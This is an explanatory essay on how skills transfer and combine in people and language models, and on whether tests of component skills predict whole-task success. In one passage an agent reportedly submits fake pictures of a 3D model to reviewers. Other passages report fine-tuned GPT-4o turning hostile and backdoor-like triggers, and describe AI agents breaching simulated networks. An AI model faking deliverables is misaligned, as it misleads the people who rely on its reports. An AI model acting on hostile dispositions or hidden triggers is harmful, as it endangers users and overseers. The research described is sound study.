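These results fit poorly with the theory that abilities correlate because they help one another develop. In the earlier example, where that help had a strength of 0.25, raising one ability should eventually raise the other by a quarter as much. The effect may be too slow to show up in a short course. Years of schooling do seem to have broad benefits. In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob estimated that each extra year raises IQ scores by one to five points. But school teaches many skills, so this gain could be the sum of many cases of near transfer.

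### Chess and other expertise

In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. A master placed about 16 of some two dozen pieces correctly, and a beginner about four. When the pieces stood on random squares, the master did no better than the beginner. Chase and Simon concluded that masters remember a real position as a few familiar groups of pieces. The experiment had only three players, and later studies found that stronger players keep a small advantage on random boards, perhaps because a few familiar groups occur there by chance.

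*Emergence is Overrated* (Kilov, 2026) collects similar findings from other fields. Expert radiologists were no better than other people at finding Waldo in a crowded picture. When researchers changed the rules of bridge, the best players had the most trouble adapting. Kilov argues that experts seem flexible mainly because they have met many situations before, and that a general AI could likewise be an "archipelago of experts" with little in common.

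There is strong evidence that expert knowledge is narrow, but it is weaker evidence that people have no general mechanisms, because comparing experts with novices cannot reveal an ability that both groups have. For example, the radiologists and the other participants could all search a picture they had never seen. A master's knowledge of chess positions may also come from a general ability to learn patterns.

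### Small steps that many tasks share

The cognitive scientist Niels Taatgen gave a more precise account of identical elements in *The nature and transfer of cognitive skills* (2013). In his theory, the elements are tiny steps that copy a piece of information from one place to another or compare two pieces, regardless of what the information is about. Checking a fare against a budget and checking an arrival time against a deadline both involve fetching a number, holding it in mind, fetching another and comparing them. Practice joins steps that often occur together into larger units, which any other task that needs the same sequence can then use.

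Taatgen built computer models of these steps and used them to simulate published experiments. The models predicted how much learning one text editor would help people learn another, and did so more accurately than an earlier theory in which the shared elements were larger rules. They also reproduced the results of experiments in which practice at switching between tasks improved scores on quite different tests of mental control. Sala and colleagues found that such far transfer disappears under good controls, so the models may explain an effect that mostly doesn't exist. The theory could still be right about the steps, because if adults have already practised the most common sequences for decades, a few more weeks should add little.

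Some evidence suggests that brains reuse parts in this way. In *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, Tafazoli and colleagues (2025) trained two monkeys to switch between three tasks. In each task, the monkeys judged either the colour or the shape of an object and answered by looking in one of two directions. One task used the same colour judgement as the second task and the same pair of directions as the third.

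The researchers looked for subspaces, which are patterns of activity across many neurons, like the combinations of activations that revealed hidden modules in artificial networks. The same subspace represented colour in both colour tasks, and the tasks with the same eye movements shared a subspace for those movements. During each task, activity passed from the subspace for the relevant judgement to the subspace for the relevant movement. But the monkeys had already learned all three tasks, so the recordings do not show that the shared subspaces would help them learn a fourth. The researchers also measured this activity without altering it.

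### The composition gap

Researchers can test how well a language model combines its skills by asking it to do two things separately and then together. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, define the composition gap, which they call the compositionality gap, using only the cases where a model gets both parts right:

gap = cases with both parts right and the combination wrong / all cases with both parts right

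*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) provides a simple example. The small model Qwen3-1.7B correctly answered both questions in each of 20 pairs, such as "Which country is the Eiffel Tower in?" and "What is the capital of France?" On questions that combined each pair, such as one asking for the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower, it got only 12 of 20 right, a gap of 40%. With different wording it got 14 right, a gap of 30%. Small models in this study often gave the intermediate answer, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country, as if they had stopped after the first step.

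Larger models have smaller gaps. Khandelwal and Pavlick tested models on four kinds of task, including naming the birth year of a book's author. In the Llama 3 family, the gap fell from 72% with 1 billion parameters to 39% with 405 billion, though it did not shrink between 70 billion and 405 billion. Writing out the steps seems to help more. The gap was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, a reasoning model of the same generation.

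A model can also answer a two-step question correctly without working out the intermediate step. When Llama 3 (3B) gave the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word, Khandelwal and Pavlick found the English opposite in its middle layers. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, they usually found no trace of the director. The model may have learned to go straight from the film to the year. Their method could have missed the director if the model stored that information in an unusual format, but adding a further test gave similar results.

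### Why knowing both facts may not be enough

Researchers can control what a model has seen by training it on invented facts. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people. The models correctly answered about 97% of questions about single facts, such as who someone's closest friend was, but only about 1% of questions that combined two facts, such as when that friend was born.

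The researchers then added text that combined facts about some of the people. In the best version with the GPT-2 design, accuracy on two-step questions about those people rose to 76%, even when the final stage of training had included no two-step questions about them. Accuracy stayed at 1% to 2% for people who had appeared only in single-fact biographies. The models had apparently learned to combine facts about particular people, which is a very narrow form of transfer.

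Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found a likely reason why a model can know two facts but fail to combine them. They studied an eight-layer transformer trained on artificial facts. Suppose a model has learned that the Eiffel Tower is in France and that the capital of France is Paris. When it is asked for the capital of France, its lower layers find "Paris" and its upper layers only have to output it. When it is asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is, the lower layers find "France". The upper layers then have to look up the capital, which they have never learned to do, so the model doesn't produce the answer.

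The model succeeded when the second fact had already served as a second step in other training questions. It also improved greatly when Zhang and colleagues made the upper and lower layers share weights and ran the information through them twice, so that the same weights could find "France" and then "Paris". The model had the knowledge for both steps, but the intermediate result reached layers that couldn't use it.

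*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found that models failed to combine two newly taught facts but could combine a new fact with one they had learned from ordinary text. This might be because ordinary text mentions familiar facts in many contexts, which gives a model more chances to learn to use them as steps towards other conclusions.

The type of intermediate answer matters too. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues excluded questions that models might answer from having seen the first and last items together. The best models succeeded 80% of the time when the intermediate answer was a country but only 5% when it was a year. The swaps in the J-space also worked well for countries but not at all for numbers. The studies used different models, so the match may be a coincidence, but both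 results would make sense if models kept countries in a format that many parts of the model can read and numbers in several formats that fewer parts can read.

The most recent results vary widely. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that models with 8 billion parameters barely learned to combine two facts silently, even after training on a trillion tokens. But OpenAI's far more capable GPT-6 Astra can often take several steps without writing anything. One question required the model to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Astra was right in all 20 attempts, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was right 30% of the time. When the question described Belgrade instead of naming it, which added a step, Astra's accuracy fell to 70%.

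### Combining seeing with reasoning

Models that accept both pictures and text often learn to handle the two at different stages of training, which makes it easier to tell the skills apart. Ontalvilla, Ormazabal and Azkune (2025), in *Multimodal LLMs Do Not Compose Skills Optimally Across Modalities*, gave seven such models tasks that needed one visual skill and one textual skill. In one task, the models had to answer a question shown as an image of text. The researchers either asked for the answer directly or made the model first copy out the text and then answer the copied question. They measured the gap in accuracy between the two methods.

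Llama 3.2 11B averaged 55.4% directly and 74.5% in two steps, although the prompts encouraged step-by-step reasoning both times. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the difference was only 0.4 points. That model is larger, but its training data also included many forms and receipts, so it may already have been trained on this combination.

Ontalvilla and colleagues then trained the Llama model to add up the values of playing cards in a picture under various rules. Its direct score on that task rose from 11% to 72%, and its score on putting cards in order, which it had not practised, rose from 45% to 61%. It improved by less than three points on most sets of questions shown as images, and got slightly worse on one. Like the people in studies of brain training, the model improved mainly on tasks close to the one it had practised.

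### Combining skills in a piece of writing

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) tests whether models can combine skills in ways they are unlikely to have seen. It uses a list of 101 language skills, such as using a metaphor, and 100 topics, such as sewing. The model is given a random topic and k random skills, and has to write a few sentences on the topic that use all the skills. Another model grades the result. There are about 79 million ways to choose five skills from 101, or 7.9 billion counting the choice of topic, so training can't have covered more than a fraction of them. GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills, while most models of the time already struggled with three.

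Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, trained smaller models on good GPT-4 answers that combined several skills. These answers combined only literary and rhetorical skills, while the test used others, such as logic and physical common sense. Training on them raised LLaMA-2-13B-Chat's success rate at combining three skills from 4% to 37%. Training on examples of single skills, including those in the test, raised it only to 5%. The researchers infer that the model had learned a "meta-skill" for combining skills in general.

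This is better evidence of a general mechanism for coordination than anything in the studies of two-step questions, although the rate was still only 9% with four skills and 2% with five. Using several skills in one paragraph is also different from using one skill's result as the input to another. A writer can put a metaphor in the first sentence and a logical argument in the second without basing the argument on the metaphor.

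*Skill Neologisms* (2026) describes teaching a small Llama model two forms of argument by creating a new "word" for each and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. When a prompt contained both words, the model could use both forms in one text, although it had not been trained on them together.

*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) applied a similar method to skills that have to be used in order. One skill moves the first digit of a number to the end, turning 26647378 into 66473782. Another swaps neighbouring digits, turning that result into 66747328. The researchers taught each skill as a block of 20 learned vectors placed before the input. When a model received two blocks at once, its average accuracy was at most 7.6%. When it applied one block, wrote down the result and then applied the other, its average accuracy was 88% to 100%.

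Retraining a skill alongside particular partners raised typical accuracy on those combinations to 98% in one model and 95% in another. Replacing each partner with a block that had learned the same operation separately, and scored at least 90% on its own, reduced accuracy to 13% and 0.5%. Two blocks can therefore perform the same operation well on their own and still not be interchangeable when another skill has to work with them. Learned blocks are an unusual way to store a skill, so ordinary training may not produce failures this severe.

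### Separate skills or a missing cue

When someone fails to apply a skill to a new task, the skill may be narrow and the task may need a different one. Or the person may have a more general ability but lack a cue for when to use it.

An experiment by Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak in 1980 supports the second explanation. Participants first read about a general who captured a fortress by splitting his army into small groups that arrived by different roads. They then had to work out how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. In one version that Kilov describes, participants read the story as part of a memory task and got no hint that it might be relevant. Only 3 of 15 found the solution. In other versions, the researchers told participants to use the story as a hint,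 and between 76% and 100% found at least part of the solution. Most people could evidently apply the idea once they knew it was relevant, though the hint may also have helped them find the answer by telling them where to look.

Hints can also distinguish between these explanations in models. Ontalvilla and colleagues tried telling models which skills to combine and in what order. Across the study's tasks, one version of the model LLaVA scored 26% when asked directly, 37% with the hint and 39% when the researchers made it work in two steps. A missing cue could therefore explain most of the gap between its direct and two-step scores. Llama 3.2 11B scored 48%, 49% and 68% under the same conditions, so the hint hardly helped, even though the model could do each step separately.

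Neither explanation fits every failure. In the experiments with digits, the prompt specified the skills and their order, so the model did not lack a cue. It also had both skills, because it succeeded when it could write down the intermediate result. It failed to connect them, as did the transformer that found "France" too late to look up its capital. A failure to combine skills is therefore weak evidence about whether a system has general abilities, unless researchers have also tried giving it a hint and letting it write down intermediate results.

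### When narrow training has broad effects

The effects of training sometimes spread much further than these results suggest. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws without mentioning them. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers in conversations unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did on those questions.

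The change seems to have depended on the apparent intention behind the code, not just the code itself. When the examples were altered so that the user asked for flawed code to teach a security class, the model learned to write the same code but did not become hostile. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found directions in the activity of such models that resembled a malicious character. Strengthening or weakening the most important direction made the bad behaviour more or less common, which is fairly direct evidence that a shared part of the model influenced many kinds of answer.

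Good behaviour does not always transfer to new situations as easily. In May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Teaching Claude Why* that training older Claude models on situations like those in a test of misbehaviour improved their scores on that test but not their results in separate audits. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas worked better, cutting the model's own misbehaviour in the test's fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is a different task. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

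How far training spreads depends partly on what the examples have in common. A model trained on examples that resemble a test can do well on them by learning what to do in those situations. When the examples instead give advice on many different dilemmas, the advice is easier to produce from reasons that also apply elsewhere. But nobody can yet reliably predict from a set of examples whether a model will learn those broader reasons or only what to do in particular situations.

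These findings are weaker evidence about skills than they may seem, because a disposition is a tendency to use one's abilities in a certain way, not a skill itself. GPT-4o could already write hostile sentences before its fine-tuning. One direction in a model's activity could alter the use of many otherwise separate skills, just as a new company policy can change how every department works even if the departments share no staff. A disposition could also stay narrow in a model whose skills share most of their parts, if the model had learned to adopt it only in certain situations.

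## Whether tests of component skills predict success on whole tasks

A model that can do every part of a task may still fail at the whole, as the composition gap shows. People who evaluate AI systems often test the parts anyway, and then have to estimate how an agent would do at the whole task. (An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out many steps on its own.)

### Why evaluators test parts

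Tests of a task's parts can give earlier warning than tests of the whole task. Suppose a dangerous task has ten stages, and three successive models can do three, six and nine of them. All three score zero on the whole task, but tests of the separate stages show that each model is closer to completing it than the last. Short tests also cost less to run and score, so evaluators can repeat them more often.

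In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind built evaluations that divide a task, such as acquiring resources, into milestones that come in a fixed order. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes how evaluators start the agent several times at each milestone, in a situation prepared as if it had already passed the earlier ones. Agents rarely complete such tasks from start to finish, but this method can show that an agent stuck at the second milestone could handle the fourth.

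### Twenty steps at 95% each

Suppose a task has 20 necessary steps, and an agent succeeds at each one in 95% of separate tests. If its errors are independent and any error ruins the task, its chance of success is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time can have very different chances of completing a 20-step task. If errors are independent and any one of them ruins the task, the agent succeeds about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). If it catches and repairs half of its errors, each step ends in failure only 2.5% of the time, and its chance of success rises to about 60% (0.975²⁰). The steps might also share a single cause of failure. If the agent understands its instructions in 95% of attempts and then gets every step right, but misunderstands them in the other 5% and gets every step wrong, its chance of success is 95%.

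The overall success rate could also be lower than 36%. If 20 steps each failed 5% of the time and no two ever failed in the same attempt, exactly one step would fail in every attempt, and the agent would never succeed. That case is contrived, but the same component scores are compatible with any overall success rate from 0 to 95%, or higher if the agent can repair its errors.

Shared causes matter even more when success is rare. Suppose an agent passes each of two milestones in 1% of tests. If its successes are independent, it will pass both once in 10,000 attempts. But Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that one hidden condition might determine both results, in which case the agent will pass both once in 100 attempts. An evaluator who multiplied the two scores would then underestimate the danger a hundredfold.

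Error correction can make an even larger difference. To have an even chance of finishing a million steps, an agent can make no more than about one uncorrected error per 1.4 million steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that finished such a task by splitting it into the smallest possible steps and correcting errors along the way. The system also discarded answers whose form suggested a mistake, partly to avoid correlated errors, because retrying doesn't help if every attempt fails in the same way. Few jobs can be split so neatly, but the result shows that a model's error rate before correction may be a poor guide to how reliable a system built around it will be.

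### A constant risk of failure

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how success changes with the length of a task, meaning how long the task takes a human. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), it introduced the 50% time horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. The horizon doubled about every seven months.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. This is the arithmetic of independent steps with minutes in place of steps. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is

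S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

The model predicts that doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds half the time at a day's work would succeed a quarter of the time at two days' work. To succeed 80% of the time, the agent should need tasks about a third as long as those it completes half the time. For 90% success, the tasks should be about a seventh as long, and for 99%, about a seventieth.

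If an agent's risk of failure stayed constant throughout a task, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been 19 minutes. METR estimated 15, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But the same error appears across models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Agents fail more often on short tasks, and less often on long ones, than a constant risk would predict.

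Human results depart much further from the model. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant risk of failure would leave a success rate of 0.4%. (Ord's essay gives 6.25%, which is the correct figure for six hours.) Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the curve might combine results from people of different ability.

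Later researchers fitted a more flexible curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ), where s sets the time scale. The risk of failure stays constant during a task if κ is 1 and falls if κ is below 1. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites κ estimates of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. The estimates for models would make the 80% horizon 3.5 to 6.6 times shorter than the 50% horizon, which fits METR's results. In 2026 Ord changed his mind and concluded that agents' risk of failure declines during a task.

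Zhao shows that this conclusion doesn't follow, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and four hours on the rest. It will succeed at 67% of one-hour tasks. If all tasks carried the same constant risk, it would then succeed at 4% of eight-hour tasks. It would actually succeed at 13%, because most of the successes at that length come from the easier tasks. The risk therefore appears to fall over time, although it is constant within every task.

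METR's tasks seem to differ in this way. In one analysis that Zhao cites, an agent's repeated runs on the same task all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Another analysis used repeated runs to correct for these differences and found that the risk of failure rises during a task.

Even that correction assumes that the opening steps of a long task are as easy as they would be on their own. Zhao tested this in four experiments with two open models, on tasks where every step could be checked. Asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the opening steps, even though those steps were unchanged. The largest part of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists the models had to read. A step may therefore be harder inside a long task than in a component test, apart from any difficulty in connecting it to other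 steps.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared three shapes for the decline in success as tasks get longer. Geometric decay, which a constant risk at each step would produce, fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success followed a threshold or cliff, with strong models staying almost perfect up to a critical length. Scores on short versions of such a task would do little to predict the drop. None of the three shapes assumed a gradually changing risk, so the study supports the constant-risk model only against fairly crude alternatives.

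### Predicting whole cyberattacks from their parts

Computer security offers some of the best data for comparing component skills with whole tasks. The security company Irregular tested two OpenAI models on short challenges in three areas and on ten long scenarios that also required planning and recovery from failures. The table gives the average success rates from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* and the product of the three component scores, which is the expected success rate if each scenario needed one independent step of each kind.

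| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |
| Product of the three | 41% | 52% |
| Full scenarios | 27% | 59% |

The product is too high for the older model and too low for the newer one. It predicts a gain of 11 points, but the actual gain was 32. This comparison is rough, because the short challenges were not steps of the scenarios and there were only 22 of them. Still, an evaluator who had only the component scores would have seen modest progress and missed the doubling in performance on full scenarios. Two of the component scores were also close to their maximum, so they could not have risen much.

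Models may fail at whole tasks partly because they are bad at choosing what to do. GPT-5.5 solved 96.3% of a set of self-contained security challenges but still had trouble deciding which weaknesses were worth exploiting, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*. In a self-contained challenge, the model doesn't have to make that decision. Agents may also fail to use abilities they have. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a task in which an agent has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of each block's height. The researchers tested the agent's height estimates separately, calculated how well it would do if it fully used that skill, and compared this with the towers it built. An agent that estimates heights well when asked may still take too few measurements when nobody tells it to continue.

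Partial progress on a task also predicts success on the whole task, though imperfectly. For one web-browsing agent, *JHiMA-WebRL* (2026) reports a rank correlation of about 0.5 between the share of subgoals completed and success on the whole task. In April 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported results on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and finished in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

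If the steps had to be completed in a strict order and each was equally likely to end an attempt, a model averaging 22 steps would finish about 46% of its attempts, and one averaging 16 would finish about 22%. Both models finished less often than that. This could be chance, since each made only about ten attempts, but it would also happen if a few of the later steps were much harder than the rest.

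The AI Security Institute's hardest network, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no route planted by its designers. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke into it in every completed run (12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra), while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The gap between Sol and GPT-6 Astra was much larger on this network than on any of Irregular's three components, where it was at most 15 points.

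The conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the testers had switched off the safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The success rate is therefore weak evidence of what the public version could do to a well-defended company. But the test did measure whether the models could find the steps of an attack for themselves, which component tests can't easily cover. The designers had planted no route, so they had no complete list of steps to test separately.

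Forecasts based on time horizons also underestimated progress. In November 2025, the institute estimated that the length of security tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months at 80% reliability, and newer models then exceeded that trend too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

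### Paid work from start to finish

The Remote Labor Index gives agents 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human reviewers judge whether a reasonable client would accept the finished work. When Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index*, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

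The index scores only finished work, so there are no step scores to predict the total from. But step success can be estimated from the total. If every project had 20 independent and equally hard steps, a total of 2.5% would imply 83% success at each step, and 41.3% would imply 96%. A gain of 13 percentage points at each step would have been enough to multiply the total by more than 16.

Factors other than better components may also raise scores. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the index, reports that an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, reached 16.1% in July 2026 after the testers added a second agent that inspected the work like a demanding client and sent it back for correction. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 per project, while other models had $50. The report adds that projects which took people longer were not reliably harder for AI, so a time horizon would be a poor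 guide to this kind of work.

It also gives a reason why whole-task tests are expensive. AI reviewers overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate nearly threefold, so the testers still needed human reviewers. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake pictures of a three-dimensional model, and a reviewer could detect the fakes only by opening the model and checking its shape.

Good scores on many separate tests do not guarantee acceptable work either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on actual tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

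### When component tests can rule a capability out

Failing a test of a component skill can be stronger evidence about the whole task than passing one. If a step is necessary, an agent can't complete the task more often than it completes that step, however its errors on different steps are related. An agent that completes the step in 2% of attempts will therefore complete the task at most 2% of the time. This limit assumes the agent gets only one attempt at the step. With 50 independent attempts, it would complete the step at least once about 64% of the time.

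Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated what evaluators can conclude when an agent fails every test. Suppose an agent fails all ten tests at each of four milestones, and evaluators want 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the task is at most 1%. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the test results support that conclusion for up to 169 tries at individual milestones. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the results support it for only up to 10 tries.

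Both figures depend on the agent being unable to skip a milestone or take another route, and on its chance of passing a milestone never being higher than in the tests, whatever happened earlier. The second condition could fail if the agent learned something useful from earlier steps, or if a person gave it a missing password or did the difficult step for it. Evaluators cannot tell from the test results whether these conditions hold, so they need other evidence about how people will use the agent.

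Evaluators can easily mistake a useful step for a necessary one. GPT-6 Astra succeeded more often on Irregular's full scenarios (59%) than on its evasion challenges (52%), so some scenarios must have needed only easier forms of evasion, allowed repeated tries or offered a way around it. Evaluators cannot be confident that they know every route through a network like Zero Energy, where the models found routes that nobody had planted. They have stronger grounds for calling a step necessary when someone controls the only route, as when a bank will not release a payment without a signature from a key that the agent cannot reach and nobody will use on its behalf.

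## What inputs and outputs alone cannot reveal

Testing whole tasks avoids some of the problems of testing their parts, but it still shows only what a system does with the inputs tried. In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), the mathematician Edward Moore proved that for any machine and any finite series of tests, some other machine would give the same results but behave differently on an input that nobody tried. Testers can identify a machine from its inputs and outputs only if they assume something about it beforehand, such as a limit on how many internal states it has.

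### Two machines that agree until the next press

A finite-state machine is always in one of a fixed number of internal states. In a common version, the current state and the latest input together determine the machine's output and its next state.

Suppose two such machines each have one button and one light. Machine A has a single state, and its light never comes on. Machine B counts presses and turns its light on at press n + 1. A tester who presses each button n times sees no difference. If n is 1,000, machine B needs 1,001 states, one for each count from 0 to 1,000. A longer test doesn't solve the problem, because another machine could turn its light on one press after that test ends.

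Knowing a limit on the number of states does solve this problem. A one-button machine with at most m states must return to an earlier state within m presses, and from then on it repeats itself. So if the light stays off for the first m presses, it will stay off forever.

Moore's example of a combination lock shows how extra buttons make testing much harder. Suppose a lock has two buttons and a light that comes on only after 20 particular presses in a row. Any wrong press resets the lock. It needs only 20 states, but its light stays off for every sequence of up to 19 presses and for all but one of the 1,048,576 sequences of 20. A tester who skips any of those sequences could miss a lock that uses it. A language model trained to misbehave only after a secret phrase would pose the same problem.

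### Complete testing with a limit on states

M. P. Vasilevskii and Tsun Chow independently found the W-method, a systematic way to test machines with a limited number of states. It checks a black box against a specification, which is a full description of the machine the box is supposed to be. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the method with a four-state machine that reads strings of a's and b's and accepts those whose second-to-last letter is a.

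The tester needs a set of strings that lead to each of the four states. The empty string, "a", "aa" and "ab" will do. The tester also needs endings that tell the states apart. Adding nothing separates the two accepting states from the two rejecting ones, and adding "a" separates the states within each pair. If the black box may have up to k more states than the specification, each test has the form

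string that reaches a known state + up to k + 1 arbitrary letters + ending that tells states apart

The middle letters take the machine through every transition out of the known states and through any extra states. The ending tests whether the machine has reached the right kind of state.

With k = 0, this produces only 14 different strings. Any machine with up to four states that handles those 14 correctly will handle every other string correctly too, however long. But raising the limit by one state requires 29 strings, by ten about 15,000, and by 20 nearly 16 million.

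According to *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022), the number of tests grows in proportion to

n² × p^(e+1)

where n is the number of states in the specification, p is the number of possible inputs and e is the number of extra states. For a language model that reads one token at a time from a vocabulary of 100,000, each extra state would multiply the number of tests by 100,000.

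A small limit on the number of states is also hard to justify. Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, point out that each additional yes-or-no variable in a system can double its number of states. A hidden memory of 100 bits could have more than a million trillion trillion states. Peleska (2008) notes that hardware limits make every computer a finite-state system, but that the resulting bound on states is far too large for complete testing.

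Vaandrager and Melse propose assuming that every state is within a few inputs of a situation testers already know how to reach, instead of limiting the number of hidden states. They proved that the W-method and several related methods remain complete under this assumption, even though it allows exponentially more extra states. The assumption is more realistic for ordinary programming mistakes, which may appear soon after a familiar sequence of actions. It doesn't help with the 20-press lock, because the lock's last state is 19 correct presses from the start.

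Even with a usable limit, the W-method would need a specification. Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design*, applied it only to the parts of a program's control structure that a finite-state machine can model. Nobody has a comparable description of everything a language model should do. Testers can use random samples to statistically bound how often a model fails, but showing that failures are rare is weaker than showing that the model fully matches a specification.

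### The same answers by different methods

Even if testers could check every input, they would learn what a system does but not how it does it. One example is modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, in which 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour dial. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add numbers on a dial with 59 positions. The networks gave perfect answers, but the researchers concluded that the networks used at least two different methods.

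Both methods place the numbers around a circle. The "clock" method adds the angles of the two numbers and reads off the result. The "pizza" method finds the point halfway between them. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer from which slice of the circle contains the midpoint. For a single circle, the two methods give each possible answer c these scores:

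clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Here a and b are the numbers to add, and w is the angle between consecutive numbers on the circle. The extra factor in the pizza score is the same for every possible answer, so it usually doesn't change which answer scores highest, but it shrinks all the scores when the two numbers are far apart on the circle. On a 12-hour dial, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the pizza method can't distinguish them, although their sums are 8 and 10.

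A dial with 59 positions has no exactly opposite pairs, but some pairs are nearly opposite. The networks compensated by using several circles with different spacings, so that a pair nearly opposite on one circle was closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, compared with 91.4% when they kept three.

How much a black-box test can reveal therefore depends on which outputs the tester sees. A tester can't tell the two methods apart from the final answers alone, but might be able to from the scores for every possible answer, because pizza scores depend on the distance between the two numbers. In the network reduced to one circle, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in scores, and the clock formula for about 75%.

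McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later disputed whether the networks used different methods. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they argue that clock and pizza are two ways of carrying out a single, more abstract procedure, which resembles finding a number from its remainders. Suppose a number between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The numbers 3, 10, 17 and so on fit the first remainder, and 10, 23, 36 and so on fit the second, but only 10 fits both. In the networks, each circle similarly narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and combining several circles leaves one.

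In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined hundreds of trained networks, along with two that Zhong and colleagues had published. The supposed clock network arranged its information in the same disc shape as the pizza network, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variation in each group of neurons they examined. They conclude that the clock method is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in these networks.

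If the researchers are right, the networks were less varied than they seemed in 2023. The researchers reached this view by examining the networks' internal activity, because the correct answers fit either account. A table listing all 3,481 sums would give the same answers without doing any arithmetic. Whether two networks use "the same method" also depends partly on how detailed the description is. Two programs, for example, can follow the same search procedure but store their intermediate results differently.

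### When the method matters

Someone who has checked all 3,481 sums and needs nothing else can ignore how the network computes them. The method matters when a system will receive inputs outside the tested range, because two methods that give the same outputs on every tested input may give different outputs on others.

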